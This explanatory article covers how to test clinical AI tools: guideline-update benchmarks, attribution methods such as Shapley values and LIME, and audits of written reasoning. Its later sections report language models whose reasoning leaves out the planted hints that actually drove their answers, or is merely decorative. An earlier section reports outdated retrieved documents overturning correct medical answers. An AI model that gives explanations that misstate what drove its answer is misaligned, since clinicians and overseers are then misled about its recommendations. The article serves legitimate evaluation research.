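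Excerpts from an article can leave out something the patient needs. One patient had Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the bowel) and an infected channel near the anus. Given only the article's section on tests, the model ordered every required scan but no antibiotics, which the article lists under treatment. It prescribed them when given the full article.

When a guideline changes, the model also has to work out which parts of the old advice still apply. Zeng and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with a benchmark called ChronoEvo. They used GPT-5 to compare earlier and later versions of the same guidelines, which produced 1,709 changed recommendations. They then gave 14 models old recommendations with evidence from the new guidelines and asked for updated ones. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revision.

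| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14. Its answers almost always reflected that the advice had changed, but more than a fifth left out or distorted part of the change. Incomplete answers can still be safe to follow. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, but they judged only 61 of those clinically incorrect as well.

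Zeng and colleagues examined which kinds of guideline change are most likely to leave old advice in a model's answers, though only for Qwen3-4B, a small model. It kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation, 10.6% when it had extended a treatment to more patients, 9.2% when it had restricted a treatment to fewer patients, and 3.0% when it had added a new recommendation. After the researchers adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts and the years between versions, the odds of keeping outdated content were about 4.4 times as high for a change of strength as for an addition, and about 3.5 times as high for a change in who should be treated. Changes to procedures also carried a higher risk.

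One possible reason is that the model carries over wording from the older guideline. Suppose a guideline used to recommend oxaliplatin for everyone whose colon cancer had reached the lymph nodes, but now lists it as an option to consider for patients under 70. Because both versions name the same drug for the same cancer, a model can get those right and still write "recommended" or drop the age limit, which is the part that matters for the watchmaker. An entirely new recommendation has no earlier wording to carry over.

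Outdated advice accounts for only some of the failures. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers but failed to incorporate the full change in 41.5%. Its common errors included omitting a condition or detail and misstating the recommendation's strength. It did worst when one recommendation had replaced another, fully incorporating only 41.1% of those changes. However, most differences between kinds of change on this measure could be due to chance.

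Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old advice reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct. The share that fully incorporated the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. A clinician who adds "use the latest guideline" to a question will probably not see much more improvement than this.

### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

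Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 pieces of official advice that had since been reversed, 87 of them in medicine. One example is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers first asked models about each piece of advice without a document. If a model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document.

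Models tend to follow the documents they are given, which improves their answers if the documents are current but makes them worse if they are outdated. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. In tests of four open models, the models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

How strongly models follow outdated documents depends on their instructions. When a Qwen model received an outdated document without being told to rely on it, 37% of its correct answers became wrong. When it was told to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, 75% became wrong. For a Llama model, the rates were 30% and 66%. Developers often want a retrieval tool to rely on its sources rather than on memory, but instructing it to do so would make it more vulnerable to outdated ones. The test documents were only a sentence long, however. A real guideline contains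 more clues to its age, and a search often returns newer pages beside it, so the rates in practice may be lower.

Printing a date on the document doesn't solve the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, from before the reversal to after it. The models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A hospital that maintains its own library for an AI tool would therefore benefit from recording when each recommendation was replaced, and by what.

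Ranking newer documents higher in the search helps somewhat. When each set contained one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that became wrong was 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points lower with this ranking. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Specialised tools against general models

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general AI models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built around retrieval from medical literature. According to heise online's *Medicine*, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York found that the general models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, performed better in all three areas they tested. This suggests that retrieval alone is not enough to correct a tool's recommendations.

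EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The general models also did better than the medical tools on questions that physicians had asked in practice.

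Both companies objected. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reports that OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and serious flaws in the method, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The researchers had used two common benchmarks, MedQA for the exam questions and HealthBench for the conversations. A panel of three AI models had assessed the answers.

Even if the scores are right, they don't show that retrieval makes answers worse. The products differ in their underlying models, instructions and answer length, any of which could explain the gap. Exam questions usually have settled answers, so access to this year's guidelines helps little. HealthBench, which OpenAI created, marks answers against lists of points written by physicians, which can favour long answers over the short ones OpenEvidence gives. Isolating the effect of retrieval requires running the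 same model with and without it, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did. The comparison does suggest that clinicians shouldn't assume a medical brand and a list of references make a tool more accurate than a general model.

### What nine doctors did with the advice

Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested whether AI advice improved doctors' plans. Nine board-certified primary care physicians split 200 of the cases, with one physician per case.

 

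Each physician first wrote a plan alone and could use ordinary reference works. The physician then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. The model had searched the web and merged four drafts, but it had not received the *BMJ* articles.

Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The score went up in 51 cases and down in 6. Physicians mostly added tests, treatments or referrals they had left out. In 4.0% of cases they added something inappropriate, and in 3.5% they dropped a test the patient needed.

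One physician saw a woman with signs of an underactive thyroid. The AI tool advised starting thyroid hormone before any blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected that advice but added a blood test the tool had suggested, and the revised plan scored higher than both the physician's original plan and the AI's.

Only 2.0% of the original plans contained a major deviation, and more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, so the low starting score doesn't mean that half the plans were bad. The grader also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which put doctors' short notes at a disadvantage. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect longer plans rather than better care. Some could also have come from simply taking a second look, since no comparison group revised its plans without AI.

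The advice influenced physicians most in the cases they knew least about. In specialist cases, adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%, and physicians left 7.5% of their plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% in ordinary clinic cases.

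## How can one test which patient facts drove a recommendation?

A user can test which patient facts drove a recommendation by entering altered versions of the case and comparing the tool's answers. Counterfactual tests, feature attribution and surrogate models all rely on this, so they work even on commercial products whose inner workings are secret. They differ in which alterations they use and how they summarise the answers.

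### Removing one fact

In an invented case, a clinic wants to know how two facts about a patient with liver cancer affect a tool's advice. The patient has a single small tumour, which favours surgery, but also has poor liver reserve, meaning the liver might fail after surgeons remove part of it. The clinic submits four versions of the case many times each and counts how often the tool recommends surgery.

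| Facts in the description | Rate of recommending surgery |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Small single tumour | 0.80 |
| Poor liver reserve | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The real patient has both a small single tumour and poor liver reserve, and the tool recommends surgery at a rate of 0.60. A counterfactual test removes one of these facts at a time. Without the small single tumour, the rate falls to 0.10, and the tool usually recommends something else. Without the poor liver reserve, the rate rises to 0.80, and the tool still usually recommends surgery. The tumour therefore drove the recommendation, while the poor liver reserve made surgery less likely but didn't change the usual recommendation.

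Deleting one fact at a time and rerunning the case gives direct evidence about one patient and one tool, but it can miss facts that each have the same effect on the recommendation. Suppose a tool advises against surgery in 90% of its answers if the case mentions a low platelet count, fluid in the abdomen or both, and in 10% if it mentions neither. Both are signs of a badly scarred liver. If the case mentions both, deleting either one leaves the rate at 90%, so a clinician who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both would lower the rate to 10% and reveal their effect.

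### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each fact a number for its contribution. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the tool's output when that fact joins the description, taken over every possible order of adding the facts:

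φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of facts, and the sum covers every set *S* of facts that leaves out fact *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the rate of recommending surgery when the description contains only those facts. The exclamation mark means multiplying the whole numbers from 1 up to the given number, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

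With two facts, the weight in the first bracket is always ½. The contributions for the surgery patient are:

- small single tumour: ½ (0.80 − 0.20) + ½ (0.60 − 0.10) = +0.55
- poor liver reserve: ½ (0.10 − 0.20) + ½ (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.15

They sum to 0.40, which is the change from 0.20 with neither fact to 0.60 with both. The effects from the counterfactual test, +0.50 and −0.20, sum to only 0.30.

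Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The counterfactual test shows what the tool would do if one fact were missing and the rest of the case stayed the same, which is what a clinician who doubts a scan report needs to know. Shapley values divide up the whole difference in the rate between a description with all the facts and one with none, so they also use versions that leave out other true facts about the patient. Poor liver reserve, for example, has a Shapley value of −0.15, but deleting it raises the rate by 0.20. In the example with platelets and abdominal fluid, each sign has a Shapley value of 0.40 for advice against surgery, but deleting either one alone has no effect.

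Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined the use of Shapley values with language models. The contributions are normally guaranteed to add up to the total change, but that guarantee fails if the model can answer the same version differently each time it is asked. Storing the first answer to each version and reusing it restores the exact sum but makes the tool look more consistent than it is.

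The number of queries is another obstacle, because each additional fact doubles the number of versions. Ten facts require 1,024 versions, and collecting 50 answers to each would take 51,200 queries. Naudot and colleagues tested a shortcut that varies only three neighbouring facts at a time, which is much faster but loses some of the guarantees.

The results also depend on which output is measured. Their experiment measured how closely each answer's text resembled the original answer, so a reworded answer with the same diagnosis could register as a change. A clinic that wants to explain a treatment choice should instead count how often each treatment is recommended.

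### LIME

LIME is an attribution method that requires less computation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that it fits a simple model to the tool's outputs for cases similar to one patient. The software generates altered versions of the patient's data, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and usually fits a linear formula whose coefficients serve as the explanation.

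The choice of weights affects the result. For the surgery patient, suppose a version with one fact removed counts a quarter as much as the original, and the version with both removed counts a sixteenth as much. The fitted contributions are then +0.52 and −0.18. If all four versions count equally, the contributions are +0.55 and −0.15, the same as the Shapley values. If the more distant versions have almost no weight, the contributions approach +0.50 and −0.20, the results of the counterfactual test.

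LIME usually draws its altered versions at random, so running it twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, on 120 cases. The researchers sorted numbers in the model's inputs into bands, much as one might replace an exact age with an age range. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did when the researchers reran it on the same inputs. In one condition, SHAP's explanations changed enough to reorder facts in the middle of the ranking. The most important facts stayed at the top throughout, so a reader who looked only at the first three would not have seen the change.

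### How many times to ask

When a clinician deletes a patient fact and gets a different answer, that fact may have driven the original recommendation, or the tool may just be inconsistent. If a tool recommends surgery in 60% of its answers to the same query, two of those answers will differ on surgery 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

The standard error of the difference between two rates shows how much of it could be due to chance:

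SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after the edit, and *n* is the number of answers to each version. With ten answers per version, the standard error of the rise from 0.60 to 0.80 after deleting poor liver reserve is 0.20, as large as the rise. With 50 answers per version it is 0.09, just small enough to distinguish the rise from chance. Ten answers per version would usually be enough to detect the tumour's much larger effect.

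### Editing a case without breaking it

Deleting words from a medical record can leave clues behind or produce a patient who makes no sense. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that edits whole concepts, such as "the patient's vital signs upon arrival". A second language model lists the concepts in a question. It then rewrites the question so that a reader can no longer tell what the value of one concept was, while leaving everything else the same. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test and measured how far the answers shifted:

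*D* = Σ *p′*(*y*) log [ *p′*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) ]

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of answers in which the model chose option *y* before the edit, and *p′*(*y*) is the share afterwards. For the surgery patient, with "surgery" and "anything else" as the two options, *D* is 0.551 for deleting the small single tumour and 0.092 for deleting the poor liver reserve. The similarity between 0.551 and the Shapley value is a coincidence. *D* is never negative, so it shows how strongly a fact influenced the choice but not in which direction. Matton and colleagues also pooled data across questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

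The researchers applied the method to 30 medical exam questions. One described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, appeared to have anorexia and refused hospital meals, and asked for the best long-term treatment. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had the largest effect, 0.32, compared with 0.10 for her refusal of further treatment and 0.07 for her vital signs. For GPT-4o, none of the three effects exceeded 0.04. The same fact can therefore influence one model's choice much more than another's. The language model that edited the questions sometimes made mistakes, and the method does not always handle related concepts correctly, for the same reason that deleting only the platelet count can mislead.

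*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used a simpler version. The researchers had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to exam questions, then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. However, answers also changed an average of 22.5% of the time, ranging from 10% to 51% depending on the model, when GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions without being asked to change their content. Some answers may therefore have changed after a deletion only because the wording was different. Other concepts may have influenced an answer that stayed the same after they were deleted, because related facts remained in the question.

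Replacing a fact, rather than deleting it, avoids leaving a gap in the case. Two cases in *MedEinst* (2026), a diagnostic test set, have identical symptoms and family history and differ in only one item of the patient's own history, which is a collapsed lung in one case and a deep vein clot in the other. But replacing and deleting test different things. A tool may treat liver reserve as average when the case omits it, and may recommend surgery more often when the case lists it as good.

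*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) contains the largest set of such edits to treatment cases. Turk wrote software to edit 224 tumour board cases, making one planned change at a time, such as replacing "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative". Certain cancer drugs target the HER2 protein, so a model should stop recommending those drugs after this edit. Turk specified the correct response to each edit before testing any model. A language model then scored each answer 1 for a correct update, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. The table shows the average scores of the weakest and strongest of six models.

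| Edit | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a failed earlier treatment | 0.58 (GPT-5.4) | 0.87 (Grok 4.20) |
| Change a tumour marker | 0.33 (GPT-5.4) | 0.52 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Remove a tumour marker | 0.23 (Grok 4.20) | 0.41 (GPT-5) |
| Add or remove past surgery | 0.04 (GPT-5.4) | 0.17 (Grok 4.20) |

The low scores for surgery are a concern because treatment after an operation differs from treatment before one, but they may partly reflect faulty edits. Three medical professionals judged 29 of the 49 surgery edits in a sample medically incoherent. The software could delete the entry for an operation while other parts of the record still implied that it had taken place. A model that treated the missing entry as a clerical error and kept its advice would have responded sensibly but scored 0. Turk reports that the scores remained low among the coherent cases, but the sample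 included only 20 of them.

Turk also scored how well each model's recommendations covered the treatments that expert oncologists had agreed on. GPT-5 ranked first for coverage but fourth for responding to edits, while Grok 4.20 ranked last for coverage but first for responding to edits. With only six models, this reversal could be due to chance. Still, even a tool that answers "chemotherapy" regardless of the edits can often agree with specialists, so a model can score well on coverage and poorly on responding to edits.

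A clinician can also ask the tool which change to a case would alter its recommendation, but the answer may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) had six models make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different, specified answer correct, and then answer the revised case. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the dose of the blood thinner heparin. In one failure, a model changed a man with bowel disease into a woman and then gave the same answer. The study used the first other option on the list as the target, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Even so, a clinician should make the change a tool proposes and ask again before believing it.

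### Surrogate models

A surrogate model describes a tool's behaviour across many patients, as the decision trees in the Korean liver cancer study did. For *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 imaginary patients by drawing values for 20 risk factors at random. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, ten times per patient, then fitted a linear regression to each model's estimates. The same increase in waist-hip ratio raised Claude's estimate about nine times as much as GPT-4's and had no clear effect on Gemini's.

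In a second experiment, the models used patients' age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well their kidneys filtered blood. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients. The gap was 22.7% for Claude and 0.8% for Gemini. A 2009 equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, but medical societies have since dropped that adjustment as unfounded. Because doctors adjust the doses of many drugs to kidney function, such an error could lead to wrong doses.

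The 22.7% measures how much race influenced Claude's estimate and is not evidence about how Black patients' kidneys work. Similarly, although having a small single tumour does matter medically, its contribution of +0.55 doesn't show that surgery would help the patient, or by how much. Only evidence about patients, such as a randomised trial, can show that.

A surrogate can also misrepresent the tool. A linear surrogate adds up separate effects, so it can't represent two facts that substitute for each other. When fitted to the four versions of the platelet and abdominal fluid example, it predicts that the tool will advise against surgery in 110% of its answers when both signs are present. Researchers therefore need to check a surrogate's predictions against the tool's answers to new cases. If they draw each imaginary patient's risk factors separately, they can isolate the influence of facts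 that usually occur together, but they also create combinations that doctors rarely or never see.

Surrogates allow the tool and specialists to be compared on the same scale, which tests of a single answer do not. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fitted the same regression to the choices of language models and of 25 physicians to estimate how much weight each gave to four values. Like the Korean decision trees, these weights describe patterns in the choices, not how the models or physicians reasoned.

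### When explanations contradict one another

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them accepted that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They considered two methods to disagree if the methods picked out different facts as most important, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a fact counted for or against the prediction. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

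Explanation methods can contradict each other even when each works as intended. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) proves this for decision systems built as networks of arguments for and against each option. Removal-based scores always correctly predict the direction of the change from removing an argument. Gradient-based scores correctly predict the effect of a very small change in an argument's strength. Shapley values account for the full difference between two options, apart from a correction for the options' influence on each other. Each kind of score can fail to do what the other two do, so a clinician with two conflicting explanations should first find out what each one measures.

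Clinicians may not find such conflicts very troubling. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants saw two cases in which a tool had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, each explained by two methods. In one case, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. In the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

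Most participants didn't mind the discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and a senior doctor pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 indicated that agreement with their own view of the patient made them trust the tool more. This is a judgement of plausibility, so it can't show which explanation was faithful.

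The participants were responding to alerts known to be correct, and the appropriate response to an alert is to look at the patient. A treatment recommendation that specialists dispute is a harder case, because nobody yet knows whether it is right and the explanation may affect which treatment the patient receives. The same senior doctor who was happy to use the tool to decide whom to see first said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use". The study was also small, recruited participants partly through the researchers' own contacts, and did not measure any decisions.

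### Why this treatment and not that one

When a tool and a specialist differ, the clinician usually wants to know why the tool chose treatment A rather than treatment B. An ordinary attribution for A can obscure the answer, because a fact that favours both treatments equally doesn't explain the choice between them. Yin and colleagues subtract one attribution from the other:

contribution to "A rather than B" = contribution to A − contribution to B

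In a simplified example, a patient with a cough and fever could receive an antiviral, an antibiotic or a drug that opens the airways. The system chose the antiviral. A raised white blood cell count had little influence on the antiviral's own score but strongly supported the antibiotic, so of all the symptoms and test results, it counted most against choosing the antiviral over the antibiotic. Asthma counted against both drugs about equally, so it had almost no effect on the comparison.

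A second experiment tested the method on criminal risk scores. The researchers deliberately trained a model to be biased by race, so they knew that race affected its ratings. For one defendant, race ranked last of eight facts in the ordinary explanation of a "medium" risk rating, but first in the explanation of why the rating was "medium" rather than "low". Across 141 such defendants, race had an average rank of 5.16 in the first kind of explanation and 2.62 in the second.

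For tools that can be queried but not inspected, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a surrogate model of how they compare options. The researchers repeatedly had language models choose between two options that differed in four attributes, then fitted a regression that shows how much each difference favoured one option over the other. They treat the regression as a reconstruction of the language model's behaviour rather than the truth about how it decides.

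A clinician can also ask the tool why it did not recommend drug B. If the tool replies that the record lacks a certain test result, the clinician can supply one and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with questions about films and people. When models said they had rejected a candidate because its profile lacked a fact, Rastogi added either a sentence stating that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the odds of switching to the candidate were about 3.6 times as high with the relevant sentence as with the irrelevant one. The result did not hold for three other models, or when the original three had more candidates to choose from. About a third of the specific complaints were wrong because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile.

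Any of these explanations can fail to reveal that a tool leaves out a new drug. Suppose a new drug would suit the surgery patient, but the tool never recommends it in its answers to the four versions. Both facts then have a Shapley value of 0 for the new drug, so the explanation of "surgery rather than the new drug" is +0.55 − 0 and −0.15 − 0, the same as the ordinary explanation of surgery. A clinician would see two sensible facts about the patient and no sign that an option was missing.

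A counterfactual test can expose the gap if it includes cases other than this patient's. The clinic can write several cases in which current guidelines clearly prefer the new drug and count how often the tool recommends it. If it never does, the original patient's facts probably don't explain why the drug was left out. The large set of answers collected for a surrogate can also reveal the gap, but only if someone compares the treatments in it with a current list, because the regression can't identify a treatment that never appears in those answers.

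A recommendation rate of zero still doesn't show whether the tool overlooked the drug or consistently rejects it. To find out, the clinic can ask again, naming the drug and including the guideline that recommends it. If the tool now recommends the drug, it had probably overlooked it or lacked the evidence for it. But models also tend to recommend whatever treatment a clinician mentions, so the clinic should run the same test with an unsuitable drug. If the tool recommends that drug just as readily, the test has shown only this tendency.

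## Do the tool's written reasons and citations show what drove its answer?

The tool's reasons and citations sometimes show what drove its answer, but a clinician can't tell when just by reading them. A language model's written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text it produces before or with its answer. It can mention a fact that had no influence on the answer and leave out the one that determined it. A citation can point to a real article that doesn't support the sentence, or to one that supports it but had no effect on the recommendation.

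### How researchers audit written reasoning

Suppose the tool justifies its advice for the watchmaker in three steps: his cancer has reached the lymph nodes, so he needs chemotherapy; two drugs prevent relapse better than one; and a three-month course keeps nerve damage tolerable. An auditor can test this reasoning by deleting a fact from the case, putting an error in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there, or adding a hint, such as a note that a senior colleague favours a certain drug.

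| Test | What a telling result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a fact that the reasoning cites | If the answer changes, the fact or its wording mattered | If it doesn't change, other facts may carry the same information |
| Cut or corrupt the reasoning | If the answer changes, the text helped to produce it | If it doesn't change, the model may have worked out the answer again from the case |
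| Plant a hint | If the answer follows the hint and the text doesn't mention it, the text left out a driver | If the text mentions the hint, its other reasons may still be false |

An unchanged answer is the hardest result to interpret because of the redundancy described in the last section. If the doctor's description also says the watchmaker's cancer is stage III, which means it has reached the lymph nodes, a model can still recommend chemotherapy because of the nodes even after an auditor deletes the direct mention of them.

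The same thing can happen when an auditor deletes part of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the result.

Few researchers have run such tests in medicine. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found only one clinical study that deleted information to see whether the stated reasons affected the answer. Most evaluations don't check this. MedR-Bench, for example, compares a model's reasoning on 1,453 cases with reasoning taken from published case reports, so a model could score well by writing a textbook argument for an answer it reached in another way.

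### Whether the cited facts matter

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and, for each reason, quoted the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The experiment is a counterfactual test of the cited facts, because the researchers removed parts of the case, although they describe this as removing reasoning steps.

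They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong. The published figures imply that deletions corrected these about a third of the time and made right answers wrong about 5% of the time. Because ChatGPT had many more right answers than wrong ones, overall accuracy still fell by two percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

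*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, which found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, also looked for signs that a clinician could use to recognise a faithful explanation. Three obvious candidates failed:

- **Correctness.** Deletions changed the answer for 21.2% of the concepts cited for correct answers and 39.8% of those cited for incorrect ones.
- **Consistency.** The researchers asked each question ten times. The more often a model repeated its answer, the fewer of its cited concepts changed the answer when deleted (a correlation of −0.47).
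- **Agreement between models.** Two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time on average, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

So a clinician who gets the same correct answer five times, and then again from a second model, still has no evidence that the explanation is faithful. The deletion test favours models with unstable answers, so its results don't show that consistent answers come with worse explanations. If a model often changes its answer anyway, a random change after a cited concept is deleted can make that concept seem to have driven the answer. A correct answer may also stay the same after a deletion because the rest of the case strongly supports it.

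In the study's worked example, GPT-4o-mini read about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect and cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, among its reasons. The researchers counted the syndrome as driving the answer because the answer changed after they removed it. But the case as printed never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, which the model had inferred, so it is unclear what they removed.

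The low overlap between models is also hard to interpret. Even when one model answered the same question twice, its two lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average, depending on the model. Some of the mismatch probably comes from different names for the same finding.

### Whether the reasoning follows a change in the case

In the largest medical audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and collected about 364,000 answers. They edited both the questions and the reasoning. For their main measure, they changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever"), or swapped words like "mild" and "severe", then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer was different.

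The table combines the results for 11 models with publicly available weights. The researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model's new reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness, and it gave the same answer.

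Much of the 72.9% may be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them they agreed that the original answer was still defensible or that the case was ambiguous, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Leaving the change out of the reasoning can be reasonable too, since an explanation of how a drug works needn't mention that the patient is now 80 instead of 45. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take a new fact into account, conclude that it makes no difference and not write this down. When they had another language model judge the reasoning by its meaning rather than by particular words, the figure was similar (74.3%), but that check doesn't show whether a model considered the fact without mentioning it.

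The stronger evidence against the explanations is the 16.6% of cases in which the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the edit. By these figures, when an edit changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the edit about 85% of the time. Two of the 11 models, Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, account for a large part of these cases, so the rate would be lower for the others.

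The two clinicians examined 75 of the changed answers, and both judged that the same 10 could have hurt a patient. In one, the tool changed its rating of a patient with signs of sepsis from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

Xu and colleagues then kept the questions the same but damaged the models' written reasoning, for instance by cutting it in half, deleting a step or replacing a key word, and had the models continue from the damaged text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also didn't help. Across nine of the models, its median effect on accuracy was −0.4 points compared with asking for the answer directly.

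These results suggest that the models could answer such questions without the reasoning they wrote. Xu and colleagues call this reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not cause the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Most of the models were small and are now old, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The written steps could matter more in a tumour board case with several interacting illnesses, which might require more working out.

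### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to each exam question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models usually chose it.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
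| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Developers train these models to accept what users tell them, so it is not very surprising that they follow hints. The missing acknowledgement is more worrying for a clinician, because an explanation based on symptoms and test results looks like independent support for a plan when the model may only have repeated an opinion in the question. Claude acknowledged hints more often than ChatGPT, but it also followed wrong hints slightly more often. The researchers searched for acknowledgements with a list of word patterns, so they may have missed subtle ones.

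A different kind of cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three sample questions whose correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but that wasn't a fault, because the pattern hadn't influenced the answers. Older models were more vulnerable, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%.

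Readers can't be expected to catch such omissions. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Both groups saw only the question and the finished text, so they couldn't tell what the model would have written if the question had been different.

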